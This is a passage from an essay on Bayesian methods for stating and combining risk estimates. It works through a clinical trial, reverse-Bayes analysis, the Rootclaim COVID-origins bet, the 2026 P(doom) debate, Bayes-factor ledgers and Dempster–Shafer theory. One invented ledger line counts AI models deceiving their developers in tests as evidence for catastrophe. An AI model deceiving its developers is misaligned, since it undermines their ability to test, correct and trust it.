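| 95% interval after the trial | 0.46–1.16 | 0.34–0.86 |
| Chance of any benefit after the trial | 91% | 99.5% |
| Weight of the evidence for a benefit (bits) | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The two readers agree almost exactly about how strongly the trial supports a benefit. The sceptic still isn't sure there is one, and a larger trial would be the obvious way to find out.

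Stuart Pocock and Spiegelhalter made a similar argument soon after the trial came out. They thought a 15–20% reduction in deaths was plausible and a 40% reduction unlikely, given what doctors already knew about these drugs, so they cut the estimated benefit from about a half to about a quarter. In 2000 an analysis that pooled six trials of treatment before hospital put the reduction in the odds of death at 17%. The explicit prior was closer to this result than the trial's headline figure was. That prior was based on earlier trials of the same kind of drug and was tested within eight years, advantages that a prior for AI catastrophe lacks.

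### Working backwards to the prior

Readers who can't agree on a prior can use *reverse-Bayes analysis*, which starts from the evidence and finds the prior at which that evidence would just fail to be convincing. The physicist Robert Matthews proposed it for clinical trials in 2001, and the statistician Leonhard Held later developed it.

For a trial, the method looks for the sceptical prior that makes the 95% interval after the trial just touch "no effect". Let s be the standard deviation of the trial result and z the size of the estimated effect divided by s, both on the logarithmic scale. The prior's standard deviation must then be

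s ÷ √(z²/1.96² − 1)

In the GREAT trial, s is 0.37 and z is 2.05, which gives a prior standard deviation of 1.21. The prior's 95% range covers odds ratios from 0.09 to 10.7. The result can therefore convince only a sceptic who was already willing to believe that giving the drug early might cut the odds of death by 90%. Hardly any treatment has an effect that large, and a reader can see the problem without choosing a prior.

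The version for a single claim is simpler:

prior odds needed = posterior odds that would count as convincing ÷ Bayes factor

If the evidence has a Bayes factor of 20 and "convincing" means more likely than not, the prior odds must be at least 1/20, a probability of 4.8%. Readers then only have to decide whether their prior is above or below 4.8%, which is easier than choosing an exact prior. They still have to accept the factor of 20, so reverse-Bayes analysis doesn't help when the dispute is about the evidence.

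### A $100,000 argument about COVID-19

The dispute over where COVID-19 came from was mostly about the evidence. Rootclaim, a company that publishes Bayesian analyses of controversial questions, had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its founder, Saar Wilf, bet $100,000 on that conclusion against Peter Miller, who argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan market. They debated for more than 15 hours in front of two judges with scientific training, and in early 2024 both judges decided in Miller's favor.

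Participants broke their conclusions down into a prior and a list of Bayes factors, as Rootclaim's method requires. The blogger Scott Alexander compared six of these analyses, from the two debaters, the two judges, himself and one other person who had followed the debate. The final odds differed by about 23 orders of magnitude, or 76 bits. Without the two debaters, who had money at stake, the odds still differed by a factor of about 50, or 5.6 bits, though the remaining four people had considered largely the same evidence.

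The lists did show where the two disagreed. The first known cluster of cases was at the market, which sold live wild animals. Miller considered this an enormous coincidence if the virus had come from a laboratory across the city. Wilf replied that an outbreak from any source might first be noticed in a crowded market. If one person gives the cluster a factor of 10,000 and another gives it 10, they differ by about 10 bits on that item alone. Someone who wants to settle the matter can then ask how often outbreaks that began elsewhere were first noticed in markets.

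Wilf and Miller also had different policies on very large factors. Rootclaim holds that no argument is reliable enough to justify them, since its reasoning may contain a mistake. The arithmetic supports this policy, at least for single items. Suppose the market cluster was certain if the virus came from the market and had a 1 in 10,000 chance if it came from a laboratory. If there is a 1% chance that the second figure is badly wrong and the cluster was to be expected either way, the factor falls from 10,000 to about 100. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the market and still differ by 6.6 bits because only one of them allows for such a mistake, and readers can't tell this from a list of factors unless the two people say so.

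The debate's outcome determined who got the money, but Rootclaim continued to believe the lab-leak hypothesis and published a long account of what it thought the judges had got wrong.

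## Ways of reporting AI risk numbers, and the objections to them

Miller and Wilf each published a list of Bayes factors, so a critic could dispute any one of them. Most people who estimate AI risk publish only the final number, and one such number started a long public argument in September 2026.

### The argument over P(doom)

*P(doom)* is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that others at the leading companies then added their own warnings, including Evan Hubinger's estimate, quoted earlier, of more than 10% within ten years.

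Articles that repeated the 10% estimate changed its terms. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards" and noted that Hubinger considered current risks low. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the ten-year limit correctly but then restated it as "by 2030". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would mean only about a 4% risk over the four years to 2030.

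Critics mostly questioned the basis for the number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complained that a probability implies expertise and evidence, while figures like Hubinger's are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment". That may be true of Hubinger's figure, but nobody can tell from the figure itself, just as nobody could tell Anna's 10% from Ben's in the opening example. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

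The longest exchange was between the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about who persuades an audience. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied by citing Pinker's record, including doubts he had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about further AI progress. In November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) gave Alexander's estimate of the probability of extinction as between one in five and one in three, a range of a factor of two in the odds, or one bit. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted by Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

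Pinker's doubts are fair evidence about whose view of AI progress to trust, but much weaker evidence about whether very capable AI would kill everyone, which is what the percentage was about. People can easily miss that difference when they have only a percentage to argue over.

### A ledger

A *ledger* would show how much of a risk estimate comes from the prior and how much from the evidence. It starts with the exact claim and a prior, with the prior's date and reference class. Each later piece of evidence gets a line with its own Bayes factor, and the last line is the posterior.

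The forum post *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* proposes something similar for ordinary talk. In an example from the discussion, someone starts at even odds that minimum wages do no harm to employment. Economic theory counts against the claim at 1:3, the abstract of a favourable paper counts for it at 1.2:1, and a survey of economists counts for it at 5:1. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives odds of 2:1, or a probability of 67%.

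Here are two invented ledgers for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Both priors date from January 2020.

| Entry | Mara | Tom | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | Species that met a more intelligent one | Earlier general-purpose technologies | |
| Prior | 5% | 0.5% | 3.4 |
| AI advanced faster than expected | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Models deceived their developers in tests | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
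| No large AI disaster so far | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Response of governments and companies | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Posterior | 22% | 0.54% | 5.7 |

Mara and Tom differ by 5.7 bits, and 3.4 of those bits were already there in 2020. If a careful review of the tests persuaded Tom to accept Mara's factor of 3, his estimate would rise only to 1.3%. If he instead accepted her prior and kept his own factors, it would rise to 5.4%. Arguing about AI progress would not bring them closer, because they already agree about it.

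Each factor has to be conditional on the lines above it. More capable models may deceive their testers more often whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so someone who has already counted rapid progress may need to give the deception less weight. The forum post also raises this problem, and the question of whether people could state only the strength of the part that doesn't overlap. They can, but this takes more thought than judging each item alone.

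Arguments and their rebuttals need the same care. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the debate as layers, starting with the arguments that first come to mind, then the usual rejoinders, then the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own arguments against worrying all came from the first layer. If an argument shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and a rebuttal completely undoes it, the odds should end up where they started, and a ledger that records only the argument would be off by two bits.

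### Combining two people's estimates

Suppose two analysts share a prior of 1%, and each then finds independent evidence with a Bayes factor of 10. Both report 9.2%. Averaging their reports also gives 9.2%, the same as if only one of them had found evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by both factors gives odds of 100/99, or a probability of about 50%.

Salamon and Rayhawk illustrate the point with a coin in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James each start with a 20% chance that the coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time. Jane tosses five heads and raises her estimate to 65%. James tosses four heads and a tail and raises his to 39%. Their estimates average 52%, but their combined tosses, nine heads in ten, support 83%, which is higher than either estimate. Jane and James can reach 83% by exchanging their likelihood ratios, 7.6 and 2.5, without listing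 any tosses.

For any two people with a shared prior and independent evidence:

combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ prior odds

Dividing by the prior keeps it from being counted twice, since both reports already include it. A reader who knows only the two posteriors can't do this division.

The formula also fails if the evidence overlaps. Both analysts still report 9.2% in every row below.

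| What lies behind the two reports | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| Two independent factors of 10 | 50% |
| A shared factor of 5, and a separate factor of 2 each | 17% |
| The same factor of 10 | 9.2% |
| A factor of 10 for one analyst, whom the other copied | 9.2% |

Copying is the hardest of these to notice. The second analyst may have seen no evidence and just trusted the first. If the first analyst then treats the second's 9.2% as independent confirmation, they count the same evidence twice and move to 50%. This is a real danger because people who publish P(doom) figures often know each other's. They could publish one number based on their own evidence and another that also takes other people's opinions into account.

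The discussion under *A new Heuristic to Update on the Credences of Others* compares two standard rules for combining probabilities, which handle this very differently. The geometric mean of the odds divides the weight among the forecasters, which leaves the two analysts at 9.2%. Upco gives each forecaster full weight and multiplies their odds, which gives 1.0%. The formula above gives the same result with a 50% prior, which neither analyst holds. A commenter there also notes that Upco's result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Splitting "no catastrophe" into two equally likely outcomes raises the analysts' combined probability from 1.0% to 2.0%.

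### Ratios or posteriors

Some people would go further and stop discussing posteriors. In a forum exchange about Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism, one commenter argued that people trying to work something out should compare evidence and likelihood ratios instead of criticising each other's final numbers. If Yudkowsky started at 80% and a critic at 0.2%, the same evidence could properly take them to 99% and 5%. The arithmetic holds, since both updates multiply the odds by about 25.

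Another commenter imagined someone who puts their chance of being murdered within the year at 62%, and said anybody would object to that number without asking where it came from. The first commenter replied that this works only because sane people share a prior about murder, so a strange posterior must mean strange evidence, but people share no such prior about AI. The second commenter then supposed that one of the worrier's two best friends had been murdered and that the worrier called 50% a prior, though it was really a bad inference from one murder.

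I think the second commenter's example also applies to ledgers, because a mistake in the prior, on the first line, can go unnoticed if critics treat it as a matter of taste. A ledger should give the reasons for the prior as well as for each factor. The first commenter also granted that you need posteriors to predict how someone will act.

Forecasters can check whether the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, but a reader of the everyday-conversation proposal asked how anyone could tell whether a survey deserves a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1. The proposal suggests a calibration game and standard ratios for common kinds of evidence, such as research papers of a given quality. Researchers could check the ratios for papers against how often such papers hold up, but they have no similar record for signs of AI catastrophe.

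### Reverse statements and ranges

An analyst who doesn't want to defend a prior can report the strength of the evidence and the prior a reader would need to reach a given conclusion. If the evidence multiplies the odds by a total factor of 10, any prior above about 0.1% gives a posterior above 1%. This is the reverse-Bayes method from clinical trials, and it suits decisions with a known threshold. Suppose a precaution is certain to prevent a loss and costs a hundredth as much as that loss. It is worth taking at any risk above 1%, so a reader who accepts the factor of 10 needs a prior above about 0.1% to justify it. A reader who thinks the factor should be 2 would need a prior above about 0.5%.

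A table can cover doubts about both numbers at once:

| Prior | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.99% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |

The results are quite informative about whether to take the precaution, because seven of the nine cells are above 1%, though their spread from 0.3% to 77% seems too wide for a useful forecast. The method's weakness is that the author chooses the range, and an author who left out the top row could claim that the precaution is always worthwhile. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids that choice by using a worst-case prior, but it suits a regulator deciding whether to approve a system better than two people trying to understand each other.

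### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that with AI risk the ignorance is much larger. Lohn proposes supplementing probabilities with Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides a person's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). *Belief* in the catastrophe is C, and *Plausibility* is 1 − N, the share that the evidence against it doesn't rule out. On the die described earlier, with one star and two blanks showing, Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6.

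Lohn converts the three numbers to a probability by dividing C by C + N. Very different states of mind can then produce the same 25%:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first person claims to know everything relevant and finds a one-in-four chance. The second knows almost nothing, and the little they know on balance counts against catastrophe. A minister who hears "25%" from both would want to know which of them claims full knowledge and which knows almost nothing. Lohn adds that the sceptics and the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could in principle have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and differed only in how ignorant they were and how strong a case they saw against catastrophe. Nobody asked them about this, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest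 different Beliefs.

The theory still needs a prior. Lohn acknowledges in a footnote that the conversion in effect treats ignorance as a 50% prior. If C ÷ N is a Bayes factor, it is 1/3 in both rows, which turns a 50% prior into 25% but a 1% prior into 0.3%. Another natural conversion, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, gives 5/12 for the die and 49.9% for the second row.

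The hidden prior causes larger errors when analysts combine opinions. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and assign none to ignorance. Dempster's rule, the theory's usual method, gives 4.2%, lower than either estimate, because it treats both as independent evidence against catastrophe. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts started at 50%. But if they started at 1%, independent evidence must have raised both estimates sharply, and the correct answer is 81%.

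The results also depend on choices within the theory. If the rest of each expert's confidence counts as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. For the experts who claimed no ignorance, Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that some cases are paradoxical. The best-known paradox comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors each give a tumour 1%, but one is 99% sure of meningitis and the other is 99% sure of concussion. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, so it makes the tumour certain.

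Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, praising it as a rich language for describing evidence. In the same 1990 paper, Pearl argued that it updates beliefs badly and that simpler methods based on likelihoods are strong alternatives for combining evidence. The theory can also leave decisions unresolved. If a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 1%, the second person's Belief of 0.1% is below that threshold and their Plausibility of 99.7% is above it, so the decision needs a further rule.

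Lohn's practical advice is better than the formal method. Lohn suggests still asking experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. A ledger already records both strengths. Mara's has a factor of 6 for catastrophe and 0.9 against, while Tom's has 2.4 and 0.45. A ledger also distinguishes having no evidence from having strong evidence on both sides. Either can leave a person's probability where it started, but the ledger is empty in the first case and might contain factors of 100 and 1/100 in the second.

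### Guessing without a reference class

The strongest objection to all these formats is that the first line is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction, and they think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves the third, personal judgement backed by a record of accuracy.

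Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's track record can't help much with rare events. A forecaster who knows every true probability but never says less than 1% would be wrong by a factor of 10,000 when the truth is one in a million. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, on a logarithmic score, that a perfect forecaster was better. The same score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

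This is a good reason to distrust anyone's 10%, and it applies fully to Mara's and Tom's priors. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind, so forecasts mostly reflect the priors people started with. If so, a ledger filled in honestly would have factors close to 1 on every line. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and a ledger is one way to do that. Some of its lines, such as the pace of AI progress, concern events that forecasters can predict and be scored on, though the step from those events to catastrophe remains untested.

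A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. That is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than forecasts of AI catastrophe do. Anyone deciding whether to act on AI risk relies on some prior.

### What a decision needs

One objection to reporting factors is that governments have to act on posteriors, and a minister can't do much with a factor of 5.4. Gowers, for example, calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. But a ledger that starts with a prior and lists the factors still ends in a posterior, so the minister has a number to act on, and readers can change the prior to get their own.

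The posterior may still be the wrong one for choosing a policy, because it can already assume that people will act to reduce the risk. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect them. We can leave human action out of the estimate for asteroids but not for AI, since people build AI, and making a system do what its users want is part of making a product. The commenter thinks this makes the probabilities useless. A milder conclusion is that the claim at the top of a ledger should state which policies it assumes, and that a government choosing between two policies needs a posterior for each.

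Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The first commenter asked that these policies also do good if the risk is high. Such policies may be easier to find than one would expect from the P(doom) figures. According to Robbins, Alexander and Pinker both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

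### Invented priors and false precision

Someone who already believes 10% can write down any prior and adjust the factors to fit, choosing a low prior to look open-minded or a high one to look cautious about new evidence. The ledger makes this harder, because anyone who claims a prior of 0.1% has to name evidence worth a factor of 111, which critics can check line by line. It is harder still if the prior comes from a dated record or a public rule like Davidson's, or if the person judging the factors can't see the running total. Edwards's students distorted their ratios when they could see it. None of these precautions helps with priors reconstructed from memory, and for those a reverse statement is more honest.

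The other objection is that a table of six guesses looks more scientific than a single guess. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

Errors in a ledger also add up. Suppose it has six factors, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by about 2.4 bits, so a posterior of 10% could easily have been 2% or 38%. If optimism or pessimism biases all six in the same direction, the error could be 6 bits. A posterior reported as "10.3%" therefore has at least one digit too many. Analysts can reduce this false precision by using only round factors such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, and by printing the range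 beside the total.
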